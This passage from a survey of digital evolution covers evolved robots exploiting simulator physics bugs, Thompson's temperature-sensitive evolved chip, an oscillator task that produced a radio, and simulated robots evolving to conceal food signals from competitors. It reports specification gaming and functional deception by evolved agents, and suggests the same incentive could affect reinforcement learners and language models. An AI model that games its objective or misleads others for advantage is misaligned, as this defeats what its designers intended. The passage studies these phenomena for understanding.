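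Simple noise would probably not have stopped Cheney's robots, though, because a cell that falls through the floor at one speed also falls through it at a slightly different speed. Jakobi later proposed a broader approach that suits such cases better. The experimenter identifies the simulator's unrealistic features and varies them so much from trial to trial that no controller can rely on them. For example, if the length of the time step changed at random, a robot that needed a long step would often fail.

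Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux took a different approach in 2013. They suspected that the controllers with the best scores in simulation often exploited badly modelled physics, so that improving the score would tend to worsen transfer to a real robot. Their method tries a few controllers on the physical robot, measures how far their behaviour differs from the simulation, and uses the results to predict the difference for the rest of the population. Selection then favours controllers with both a high simulated score and a small predicted difference. With about ten physical trials in each of two tasks, they obtained controllers that worked well on a small wheeled robot and on a four-legged walker with eight motors.

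Another option is to restrict the simulation to motion it can calculate reliably. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a survey of work that followed Sims's, describes a project in which Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack built real robots from crawlers that had evolved in simulation. Their simulator handled only slow, quasi-static movement, in which the structure settles into a position of minimum energy. A simulated body without momentum cannot build up energy by twitching, but it cannot run or jump either, so the restriction also rules out much legitimate movement.

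Physical trials can also come after evolution. Antoine Cully and his colleagues used simulated evolution to build a large collection of varied gaits for a six-legged robot. When the real robot was damaged, it tried promising gaits from the collection and settled on one that still worked, in under two minutes. A gait that depended on a simulator error would have done badly in those trials. But methods that need a real robot cannot help with NERO's soldiers or Sims's swimmers, which had no physical counterparts.

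### Search, simulator or both

The second step in the argument from digital evolution to AI is that unintended strategies come from selection itself, not from a few faulty set-ups. In these cases, each exploit of false physics needed both a fault in the simulator and a search that found it. The bug in the Torque engine was little known, the physicists had tested their carbon model, and Sims's integrator worked well for typical motion. People who use such software tend to stay within the range where it works, because they already have a sensible use in mind. Selection isn't limited to that range, so the population moves outside it when scores are higher there and mutations can reach it.

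Sims wrote in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, even one caused by rounding errors. That is too strong as a general rule, because a population can exploit an error only if some mutant triggers it and doing so increases fitness more than the alternatives. In the spring example with drag, a population that never moved faster than ω = 10 would gain nothing from Euler's method.

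Other kinds of search can find such faults too. The factor 1 + h²ω² does not depend on how the controller arose, so any method that rewarded speed and could produce fast twitching might exploit the extra energy. Bugs have raised the scores of an evolved player of the Atari game *Q\*bert*, and also of agents trained by other methods, such as the players in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. But some exploits depend on what the search can change. Cheney's robots needed to lose cells and Sims's towers needed to grow taller, and a method that adjusted only the neural network of a fixed body could not have made either change.

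The repairs give mixed support to the second step. In NERO, one correction was enough to produce the intended behaviour, and Sims and Cheney also obtained realistic movement after several patches. This suggests that selection favours whatever scores highest among the variants that appear, whether or not it is an exploit. Once an exploit no longer raises the score, the highest-scoring behaviour can be the one the experimenter wanted. In Krcah's and Punch's experiments, however, another unwanted solution appeared after the repair, which suggests that the pressure continued after the first fault was fixed.

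The difference may come from how hard the intended task was. Walking around a wall is easy for a robot that can already walk, so NERO's population had a good alternative once the wall-climbing stopped. Krcah's creatures that jumped without exploiting an error rose only 7 centimetres, and a new low-energy form of carbon may have been very hard to find or may not have existed. In those cases the next loophole was easier to reach than a real solution with the same score. This explanation fits the cases, but there are only a few, and researchers remembered them because the results were strange. A direct test would put the same bug into an easy task and a hard one, run each many times, and count how many populations exploited it.

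## Evolved circuits and robots that worked in unexpected but valid ways, from 1996

A strange solution that depends on errors in a simulator's physics is as much a product of the simulator as of the evolutionary search. Some researchers have avoided this problem by evolving circuits and robots in real hardware, where every trial obeys the laws of physics. Others have evolved simulated robots that move in odd ways without obviously relying on a physics error.

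### A chip that told two tones apart

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit by testing each candidate on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic units called cells, whose functions and connections software can change (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). He used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. A genome of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it exchanged signals with.

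The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves against a clock or a capacitor that charges at a known rate, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal crosses one cell in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

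Each trial played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and a separate device added up the output voltage over each burst. If i(t) is the total for burst t, the fitness was

F = (1/10) · | k₁ · (sum of i(t) over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of i(t) over the 10 kHz bursts) |.

A circuit therefore scored well if its average voltage differed between the tones. The constants k₁ and k₂ were almost equal, but without them a useless circuit that copied its input to its output gained a small score from a quirk of the measurement, and the search could not get past it. Thompson had also tried a score that registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, but that failed too. He stresses that a score must reward very small improvements.

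None of the first 50 random circuits could do the task. The best gave a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input, and by generation 2,800 it was nearly right. By then it had swapped its outputs, giving the low voltage for the 1 kHz tone where earlier circuits had given the high one. The swap did not affect fitness, which depended only on the size of the difference between the two outputs. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000. The experiment took two to three weeks.

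Some of the intermediate circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors, which designers keep almost always fully on or fully off. Between those extremes, the transistors act as amplifiers. The fitness function rewarded a clean output but did not constrain the signals inside the circuit, so the evolved circuits could use the gates as amplifiers in feedback loops.

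### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson traced the wiring and found that only about half of the circuit had any path to the output. He then held the cells' outputs at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and kept each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without making it worse.

Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them at a constant value badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its result as an input. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

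Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the population had experienced. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output flickered to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues describe a greater sensitivity to temperature, writing that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. They also write that it exploited peculiarities of that particular chip.

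He did not test a second chip in this study, but he moved the final population to a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, so it was sensitive to small differences in the silicon but still worked. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered completely.

Thompson also tested the circuit on tones that were not used during its evolution. It gave one steady voltage for all tones below 1.6 kHz and another for all tones above 4.5 kHz, and wavered only in between. Testing with new tones distinguishes a disposition from a trick that works only on the original ones, and the circuit sorted low tones from high ones in general.

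### An oscillator task that produced a radio

Paul Layzell, who had also worked at Sussex, built a board of programmable switches that could connect electronic components in any arrangement. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to use the board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. The target was a 25 kHz signal, using ten transistors and no capacitors.

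Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so at first selection had nothing to work on. Layzell therefore rewarded the strength of the output even when it was only noise. The fitness of a circuit with average output strength a and average frequency f was

F = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and just a below that. The ratio of the lowest measured frequency to the highest rewarded a steady signal, and k was a constant.

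Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but, on an oscilloscope, showed only a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Printed tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna, connected to an open switch with the very high resistance such a receiver needs. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

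The radio was a real receiver, but it wasn't a valid solution to the oscillator task. It is partly a case of a misspecified fitness function, because circuits could earn points for amplification alone. Using real hardware rules out simulator exploits, but it doesn't fix a misspecified fitness function.

Even the successful oscillators depended on their particular parts and surroundings. When the experimenters replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a connection to ground, and they failed without it.

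Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can affect a circuit. Nobody simulating an oscillator would have included the emissions from the office computers. Hardware evolution can use real physical effects that the experimenter did not consider, whereas the creatures in faulty physics engines exploited errors in the simulation.

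### Robots with missing abilities

In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that its main motor no longer worked, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. According to Lehman and colleagues, the arm slowly moved its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia swung the whole robot round. It repeated this until the arm reached the target.

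The motor was dead because of a simulator bug, but the bug didn't help the arm. Repairing the motor would have made the task easier, whereas fixing the physics took away the advantage Sims's swimmers got from twitching.

A team that included Carlos Maestre and Stéphane Doncieux was collecting ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In one experiment, they deliberately prevented the gripper from opening and closing, expecting the arm to push the box about clumsily. Some controllers instead swept the gripper fast across the table and hit the box at an angle that forced the fingers apart, leaving the box in the gripper's hold. This was an effective way to move the box, but it undermined the purpose of the experiment. On a real robot, it would depend on how far the fingers could give without breaking.

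This team and Antoine Cully's, which built the collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, both used a search method called MAP-Elites. It divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best controller found for each square. Cully's grid recorded how much of the time each of the six feet touched the ground. With five levels per foot, for example, it would have 5⁶ = 15,625 squares, and the method searches for the fastest gait in each.

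One square required all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time, and the team assumed it would remain empty. The search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team had left the first few tenths of a second out of the measurement, so the flip did not count. The gait met the condition, and it might be useful to a robot with six damaged feet. The researchers had overlooked it because they took "no feet on the ground" to mean "no contact with the ground".

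### Why the light-seeking robots drove in circles

The robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built to drive to a lamp suggest why evolution settles on one valid solution when others exist, which the earlier cases don't explain. Many of the robots reached the lamp by spinning in lopsided circles, and so few numbers controlled them that one can count the alternative solutions.

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, put eight small robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. The robots evolved among themselves, without a central computer to select them. A robot gained virtual energy whenever it reached the lamp. The more energy it had, the more often it broadcast one of its genes, slightly mutated, to any robot close by, and the less likely it was to accept a gene from another robot.

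Each genome held four whole numbers between −8 and 7. A signal s was 1 if the left light sensor was brighter and 0 otherwise, and the motor speeds were

left = b₁ + w₁ · s,  right = b₂ + w₂ · s.

In the textbook steering solution, the left wheel runs faster when the lamp is on the right, and the right wheel when it is on the left, so the robot always turns towards the brighter side. This requires b₁ to be greater than b₂, and w₂ to exceed w₁ by enough to reverse that difference. In a looping solution, the same wheel is faster in both cases, and the signal only tightens or widens the curve.

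Of the 16⁴ = 65,536 possible genomes, 6,580 (10%) make the robot steer towards the brighter side, and 45,800 (70%) make it loop, turning the same way whatever its sensors register. The ratio of looping to steering genomes is higher near the starting point, which matters because every robot began with four zeros and a mutation changed a number by at most one. Among the 625 genomes whose numbers all lie between −2 and 2, 6% steer and 59% loop.

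This count covers only the direction of turning, and many genomes of both kinds would never reach the lamp. A good steering robot also has to turn gently while moving fast, which leaves even fewer genomes. Lehman and colleagues report the difference in volume as a finding, but in 2002 Watson and colleagues offered it only as one hypothesis they had not yet tested.

The researchers had other hypotheses too, because looping also seemed to perform better. Over six runs, the evolved robots reached the lamp more often on average than robots with the best weights the researchers found by hand, and a statistical test put the probability of a real advantage at 0.935. The robots read their light sensors only at intervals. If a steering robot moved fast, it could travel too far before registering that the lamp had changed sides, so the hand-tuned version had to run its motors below top speed. Looping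 robots went faster. They may also have coped better with walls, collisions and small differences between robots.

The effect of volume is easier to see when performance is equal. Suppose 40% of genomes spin, 0.4% steer, and both kinds reach the lamp equally often. Blind search then finds spinners 100 times as often as steering robots. A random starting population of 50 will contain about 20 spinners, and the chance of even one steering robot is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or 18%. The spinners soon fill the population. A steering mutant that appears later has no advantage, so it will usually die out by chance.

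If steering scored twice as high, a single mutant could still take over the population, as long as a few mutations could turn a spinning genome into a steering one. So volume matters most when the solutions are about equally good, or when the better one is so rare that it hardly ever appears.

### A bias towards simple forms

A genotype–phenotype map is the rule that turns a genome into a body or a behaviour. If many genomes lead to one outcome and few to another, the map is biased, and the bias may follow a pattern. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, looked for such a pattern in shapes made of square tiles that stick together along matching edges. The genome described up to 16 kinds of tile, and the fitness function rewarded all 13,079,255 possible shapes made of exactly 16 tiles equally.

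Only 17 of the shapes have the fourfold symmetry of a square or a pinwheel. Those 17 made up about 30% of the outcomes, compared with about one in 770,000 if every shape had been equally likely to evolve.

Selection cannot explain this, because it did not favor one shape over another. Far more genomes produce the symmetrical shape, because it needs less of the genome. Describing one tile takes 24 of the genome's 384 bits. An irregular shape may need a different tile in every position, which fixes nearly all of the bits. A symmetrical shape repeats its parts, so it might need only three kinds of tile. The other 312 bits can then take almost any values that do not make the spare tiles stick to something.

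The general result comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If K(p) approximates the complexity of an outcome p, the probability that a random genome produces p is at most

P(p) ≤ 2^(−a·K(p) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on the outcome. For the tiles, K(p) was the number of different sticking edges that a shape needs, and Johnston and colleagues illustrate the limit with a = 0.75 and b = 0. With those values, four extra kinds of edge make the upper limit eight times lower.

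Johnston and colleagues also sampled 100 million random genomes without any selection. How often a shape appeared in the sample closely predicted how often it evolved. This held across different mutation rates and even when each shape received a random fitness value. Natural RNA follows a similar pattern. Of roughly three million possible folded structures for strands 30 units long, a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603, and simple structures were much more common among them. They also cite work on neural networks in which the outputs that random weights produce most often were about as probable after gradient training.

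This makes evolution's biases look regular rather than arbitrary, although Johnston and colleagues say that the bias may be weak for traits that many genes influence. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that he bred on a computer as a simple model of growing bodies, but notes that evidence from real developing organisms will be harder to get. Symmetry can also come from the problem being solved. According to *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022), the best solution to a problem with simple constraints is often simple, however the genome encodes it.

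Sampling genomes at random would not have helped anyone predict Thompson's circuit either. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible genomes for his corner of the chip, and none of his first 50 could do the task at all. Selection built the circuit from thousands of small improvements, which would almost never occur together in a random sample.

### When the strange solution is a good one

Thompson's circuit is probably the clearest example so far of an alien strategy. He explains that an engineer would not have designed it because engineers divide a system into parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and build larger parts from those. They have to because nobody could work with the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Evolution in hardware selects only for what the whole circuit does, so it does not need those restrictions. The circuit is alien because people could not have kept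 track of it while designing it, which reflects the limits of human engineering more than any purpose in the circuit.

The robots are much less alien. The looping, the swinging arm and the elbow-walking were unexpected, but each makes sense as soon as one watches it. Engineers partly share evolution's bias towards simple, repetitive forms, since they also like to build with a few standard parts. None of these cases reveals any motives.

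Some of the strange solutions were robust. Looping worked at speeds where steering failed, while Thompson's circuit and Layzell's oscillators were sensitive to temperature or to the exact parts used. Much of this difference probably comes from the conditions in which they evolved. Thompson's circuit evolved on one corner of one chip, while the loops evolved on eight slightly different robots that kept getting in one another's way, so a controller that suited only one robot would not have spread far.

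Thompson proposed to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on its performance across all of them. He was not certain this would work, but he saw good reason to believe that evolution could find a general solution more easily than a specialised one.

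## Robots that evolved misleading signals, from 2007

In 2007, a group in Lausanne, Switzerland, reported simulated robots that misled one another, whereas the programs in Avida had given misleading results on a test written by Charles Ofria. Each robot had a blue light that could help the others find the food they were all competing for. Under most of the conditions the researchers tried, the light did help, but under one, the robots stayed dark at the food and lit up elsewhere.

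We know how often the misleading signals evolved in this case, unlike in most of the earlier ones, because the researchers bred 20 separate populations under each set of conditions and reported how many showed each behavior.

### Food, poison and a blue light

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues wanted to know when animals will share useful information at a cost to themselves. They put ten robots at random places in a square arena three metres wide, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite corner. Both gave off the same red light, visible from anywhere in the arena. A robot could tell food from poison only by driving over the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison.

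Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained one point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each colony of ten robots went through ten one-minute trials. Every robot could also switch on a ring of blue light around its body without losing points. Only eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away from it, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its own place.

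The controller was a very small neural network, with ten inputs wired directly to three outputs. One input registered food and another poison. The other eight gave the amount of red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Two outputs drove the robot's left and right tracks, and the third controlled the blue light. Each of the 30 connections had a weight between −1 and 1, written in 8 bits, so the genome was 240 bits long. The light came on whenever the weighted sum of the inputs was positive:

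w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ > 0.

In her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) describes the same experiment with an eleventh, constant input, for a total of 33 weights and 264 bits.

A single negative weight is enough for such a network to hide the food, as an example with invented weights shows. Suppose the red light adds 0.3 to the sum wherever the robot is, and the food input has a weight of −0.8. Away from the food, the sum is 0.3 and the blue light is on. When the robot reaches the grey paper, the food input jumps to 1, the sum drops to −0.5, and the blue light goes out. After the robot leaves, the food input fades by 5% every twentieth of a second, so a robot that others have pushed off the food lights up again about a second later.

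### Who shared genes, and who was scored

Each population had 100 colonies, or 1,000 robots, and evolved for 500 generations from random genomes. One of the two things the researchers varied was relatedness, the genetic similarity of the robots in a colony. In some populations, each colony consisted of ten robots with the same genome, giving a relatedness of 1. In others, the researchers assigned 1,000 genetically different robots to colonies at random, giving a relatedness of 0.

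The researchers also varied the level of selection. Under individual selection, the 200 highest-scoring robots in the whole population became parents. Under colony selection, all 200 robots from the 20 colonies with the best average scores became parents, regardless of their individual scores.

This made four combinations, with 20 populations in each. For comparison, the researchers evolved another 20 populations per combination with the blue lights disabled.

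| | Colony selection | Individual selection |
|---|---|---|
| Identical robots (relatedness 1) | Lights marked the food or the poison, and colonies did better than without lights | Lights marked the food or the poison, and colonies did better than without lights |
| Unrelated robots (relatedness 0) | Lights marked the food or the poison, and colonies did better than without lights | Robots lit up away from the food, and colonies did worse than without lights |

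When the robots in each colony were identical and selection acted on whole colonies, two signalling codes evolved. In 12 populations the robots lit up mainly near the food, and in all 12 they approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. The food code scored higher, averaging 259.6 against 197.0. On the scale in Mitri's thesis, where a robot that spent the whole trial at the food would score 1, these averages are 0.43 and 0.33. Floreano and colleagues suggest the food code did better because a robot at the food can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, and others can see its blue light even when feeding robots block the food's red light.

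None of the eight populations with the poison code switched to the better code in the last 200 generations. A switch would have required the signal and the response to change together. If a colony's robots began to light up at the food but still fled from blue light, they would drive each other away from the food.

Robots used the poison code less in the two mixed treatments. Identical robots under colony selection signalled 82.3% of the time when they were at the poison, compared with 18.3% for identical robots under individual selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under colony selection. The less-used code was easier to abandon, and four populations in the mixed treatments switched from signalling at the poison to signalling at the food.

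### What kin selection predicted

Biologists had a theory that accounts for this pattern. Genes for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. William Hamilton's rule, as Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, give it, is that a behaviour becomes more common when

r·b − c > 0,

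where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the one it helps, and r their relatedness.

Suppose a robot's light brings another robot to the food 20 seconds sooner, so the newcomer gains 400 points and the signaller loses 50 to the extra crowding. Selection favours the light when r·b − c is positive, where r is the relatedness of the two robots, b is the newcomer's gain and c is the signaller's loss. Here r·b − c is 350 if the robots are identical and −50 if they are unrelated. Selection favours staying dark when relatedness is below one eighth.

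Colony selection can favour helping even when r is zero. Either all the robots in a colony become parents or none do, so a robot that loses a few points but raises the colony's average can improve its own chance of reproducing. The signals failed only when unrelated robots were scored individually, which gave them neither kinship nor a shared score as a reason to help.

The same laboratory tested Hamilton's rule on a different task. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024), the robots could push small tokens to a nest alone or join others to push tokens too heavy for one robot. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which gave them the highest individual scores, while related robots cooperated on the heavy ones even though this lowered their own scores.

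### Why the robots still approached the light

The misleading pattern appeared in all 20 populations with unrelated robots and individual selection. Colonies in these populations scored 4.7% lower than colonies without lights, whereas lights raised scores by 7.1% to 16.7% in the other three treatments.

The robots' response to the lights was harder to explain. In 17 of the 20 populations, robots still tended to approach a lit robot, although they should do better by avoiding lights if lights are more common where there is no food. Floreano and colleagues measured this by placing each robot half a metre from a stationary, lit robot and checking after half a second whether it had moved closer or farther away.

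Floreano and colleagues thought the reason lay in the early generations. A robot with random weights switches its light on more or less at random, but once robots can find the food, they gather there. If six of the ten robots are at the food and each is lit half the time, then on average three lights are on at the food and two are scattered over the rest of the arena. The robots are not yet signalling, but one that heads for the brightest patch of blue will often find food. Biologists call such accidental information a cue.

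Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this explanation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, using only unrelated robots and individual selection. In their first experiment, the computer switched every light on at random half the time, so only the robots' other behaviour could evolve. After the second generation, blue light was consistently stronger near the food than in the rest of the arena. After the ninth, the robots were consistently attracted to the light.

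In the second experiment, the use of the light could evolve too. Mitri and colleagues measured how much the light gave away by ranking the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue and recording how often the food lay in each. If those shares are p₁ to p₄, the uncertainty about the food's direction is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄),

and the information in the light is

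I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4.

I is 0 when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 when the light always reveals the food's direction. In the evolving populations, it peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. It would have that value if, for example, the food lay in the bluest quarter 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and in each of the others 16% of the time.

The information then fell steeply until about generation 46, because robots that lit up at the food attracted competitors and lost points. After generation 52, the robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

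The attraction to blue therefore evolved first, when the light was an accidental clue, and concealment evolved later. This order explains how a signal can mislead receivers that would seem better off ignoring it. The robots had evolved to follow the light when doing so helped them.

### Why the information never fell to zero

The information the light gave away levelled off after 50 to 100 generations and stayed above zero until the end of the experiment, so the concealment was never complete. The robots also remained slightly attracted to blue. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average attraction was 0.06, compared with 0.2 when the lights flashed at random.

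Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. When robots are strongly attracted to blue light, one that lights up at the food soon draws others and loses fitness as a result. As lights at the food become rarer, following them brings less benefit and the attraction weakens. A robot that does light up there then loses little, and mutation keeps producing such robots.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that in each generation mutation turns a fraction μ of the robots into ones that light up at the food, while selection removes a fraction s of those already doing so. If q is their share of the population, it stops changing when

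s·q = μ.

With μ = 0.002 and a constant s of 0.05, q settles at 4%. But if s falls as q falls, because the other robots stop paying attention, say s = 0.05q, then the balance becomes 0.05q² = 0.002, and q settles at 20%. The experiment was more complicated, since attraction takes generations to evolve, but the same feedback operates.

The direct evidence for the feedback is modest. The penalty for lighting up at the food tended to be larger when robots were more strongly attracted to blue, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations. In another version of the experiment, the researchers cut mutation and recombination a hundredfold from generation 250, and the robots lit up near the food a third less often, as the explanation predicts. But the light still provided as much information about the food's position, because more robots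 now reached the food, and even occasional flashes from a larger group were enough to reveal it.

The weak selection also left the robots very different from each other. In the last ten of the 500 generations, 61.5% never lit up near the food, while 11.2% still did so more than half the time despite selection against it. About a third avoided blue light, and a little over a third were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average.

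### Relatedness by degrees

The 2007 experiment compared only identical and unrelated robots. In 2011 Mitri, Floreano and Keller, in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, filled in the values between them. They defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender, and set it by mixing clones within groups of eight. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, the sender is one of the seven clones with probability 7/8, and six of the seven other robots are then copies of it. The relatedness is

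7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75.

The researchers evolved 30 populations at each of five levels of relatedness (0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1), always with individual selection. As relatedness increased, the lights became more reliable guides to the food, with a correlation of 0.58. The robots' scores also rose, though not between 0.75 and 1. In comparison populations whose robots could not see blue, scores did not increase significantly with relatedness, so the benefit seems to have come through the signals.

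Related robots lit up more at the food and less elsewhere, but the total amount of light hardly depended on relatedness. When Mitri and colleagues deducted a few points for using the light, relatedness still made the signals more reliable.

Something similar happens in bacteria that coordinate by releasing signal molecules. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports a selection experiment in which signalling partly broke down when relatedness was low, and the bacteria made less use of a gene involved in producing the signal. This makes it less likely that the robot results come from a peculiarity of the arena or simulator.

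### Concealment or deception?

In 2007, Floreano and colleagues called the unrelated robots' strategy deceptive. Two years later, Mitri wrote in her thesis that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but were concealing information. Her chapter on the experiment follows the 2007 article closely but does not call the signals deceptive.

In the 2009 measurements, the robots began by lighting up about half the time everywhere. They then lit up less and less, with the greatest decrease at the food, so they mostly stopped giving their position away. The great tits mentioned in Mitri's thesis come closer to lying, because they give false alarm calls to scare other birds away from crowded food.

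But concealment alone doesn't explain why the lights lowered the colonies' scores. If the robots had only switched their lights off, they should have done about as well as robots with no lights. In the 2011 study, unrelated robots that could see blue light also scored lower than unrelated robots that could not. Mitri's thesis describes a signal as deceptive if it leaves the receiver worse off than if it had not perceived the signal, and by that standard the lights were deceptive on average.

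Mitri traced the loss to the 2.3% of robots with the strongest attraction to blue or avoidance of it. These scored about 0.01 on average, while robots with the best level of attraction scored 0.29. But if 2.3% of a population drops from 0.29 to 0.01, the overall average falls by only about 2%, so this accounts for roughly half of the 4.7% loss. The best level of attraction was 0.09, slightly above zero, so mild attraction to blue did no harm.

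Some of the robots' behaviour can still fairly be called functional deception, which requires no intention, because lights away from the food could attract robots that followed them too readily. But there is stronger evidence for concealment, which also describes more of their behaviour.

### What later accounts changed

Yong's National Geographic article *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (2009) reports the 2009 experiment accurately in most respects, including the wide variation among the robots. But its headline uses the word "deceive", which Mitri rejected in her thesis that year. The article also opens by describing ten machines moving around an arena in a Swiss laboratory, and it never mentions that they evolved in a simulation.

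The researchers ran the 2007 experiment in a physics simulator modelled on an existing robot, because the trials for the 80 populations with lights would have taken 76 years with real robots in a single arena. They then loaded an evolved genome into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had. The article does not specify which treatment the genome came from, so this test is not evidence that physical robots misled each other. The results from 2009 and 2011 also come from simulation.

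Some retellings add that robots signalled at the poison, as if to lure others there, or hid behind the food to avoid being seen. These details come from personal communication, and no counts were published. The 2009 data do show more light near the poison than near the food, but that could simply be because selection had reduced the light near the food. The supposed lure is also easy to confuse with the signals that eight populations of identical robots gave at the poison in 2007. In seven of those populations, the other robots stayed away from the light, so it worked as a warning.

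The simulation is less of a concern here than it was with Sims's swimmers, because the robots did not benefit from an error in the physics. Concealment helped them because they competed for limited space around the food, as they would in a real arena.

### Two codes from the same conditions

Hamilton's rule predicts whether robots will share information, but not how. In the 2007 experiment, robots under identical conditions evolved a signal for food 12 times and a signal for poison eight times. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, examined where such differences come from.

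Twenty populations of simulated robots evolved for 1,000 generations, in groups of 20 identical robots. There was no poison, and a robot could detect the food only when on top of it. Each robot had a blue light and a green one. In every population, the robots came to mark the food with one of the two colours. In 11 populations they used only that colour. In the other nine, they also showed the second colour while away from the food, so other robots could tell where there was no food.

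The two groups of populations began to diverge within the first ten generations, depending on which changes happened to appear and spread first. In the nine populations with two signals, colonies already did worse after the first generation if the researchers blocked the second colour away from the food, because the robots had started to depend on it. Yet the simpler code was more efficient, with an average score of 0.196 against 0.168 for the two-signal code.

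The researchers then put ten robots from one population into an arena with ten from another. The scores of the one-signal populations fell by 43.6% on average, to 0.111, while those of the two-signal populations fell by only 16.1%, to 0.14, so the less efficient code now scored higher. Wischmann and colleagues had never selected for performance alongside robots from other populations, so this robustness was a by-product of a chance event early in the robots' evolution.

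Someone who knew the rules of this arena could have predicted that the robots would mark the food, but not whether they would use blue or green or add a second signal. These details are arbitrary, much as words are, and no more alien than words. The other robots in the arena also affect which code is better, and the original score did not measure this.

### How alien the misleading signals were

People also keep quiet about a good supply they would have to share, as anglers do with fishing spots. A human designer whose robot had to compete with nine unrelated ones would probably switch off its light at the food too, so the robots' behaviour is hardly an alien strategy. Kin-selection theory had already identified the conditions under which it should appear. The robots' lasting attraction to blue did surprise the researchers, but it makes sense given the order in which the two behaviours evolved.

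The resemblance to anglers is not evidence of a human-like motive. An angler who keeps quiet about a good spot usually knows that others would come if they heard about it. Each robot's network had about 30 weights, no layer between input and output, and a memory of food that faded within seconds. Nothing in the network represented what another robot had seen or would do. The behavior evolved because lights attracted competitors, so robots that lit up at the food left fewer offspring.

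The robots had the same bodies, sensors and type of network in all four treatments of the 2007 experiment. Whether their signals helped or misled depended on which robots shared an arena and whose scores counted. We can learn a good deal from this about the incentives the robots evolved under, but very little about values. The incentive to mislead does not depend on mutation, so it could also affect agents that learn to signal through reinforcement learning, or language models competing for an audience.

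For an engineer who wanted well-fed colonies, the individual score would be a misspecified fitness function, because a robot could raise its own score by keeping the others hungry. In the 2007 experiment, either filling each colony with clones or selecting whole colonies removed that incentive without changing the controller. However, selecting whole colonies of unrelated robots produced the lowest scores of the four treatments when the lights were disabled, probably because an average over ten different genomes is a poor measure of how good each one is.

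## The 2018 collection of cases and what anecdotes can show

Most of the earlier cases had no counts, unlike the robot experiments in Lausanne. For years, researchers in digital evolution shared these stories by word of mouth, as jokes in the lab and in conference talks, and a story could be lost when the person who told it retired.

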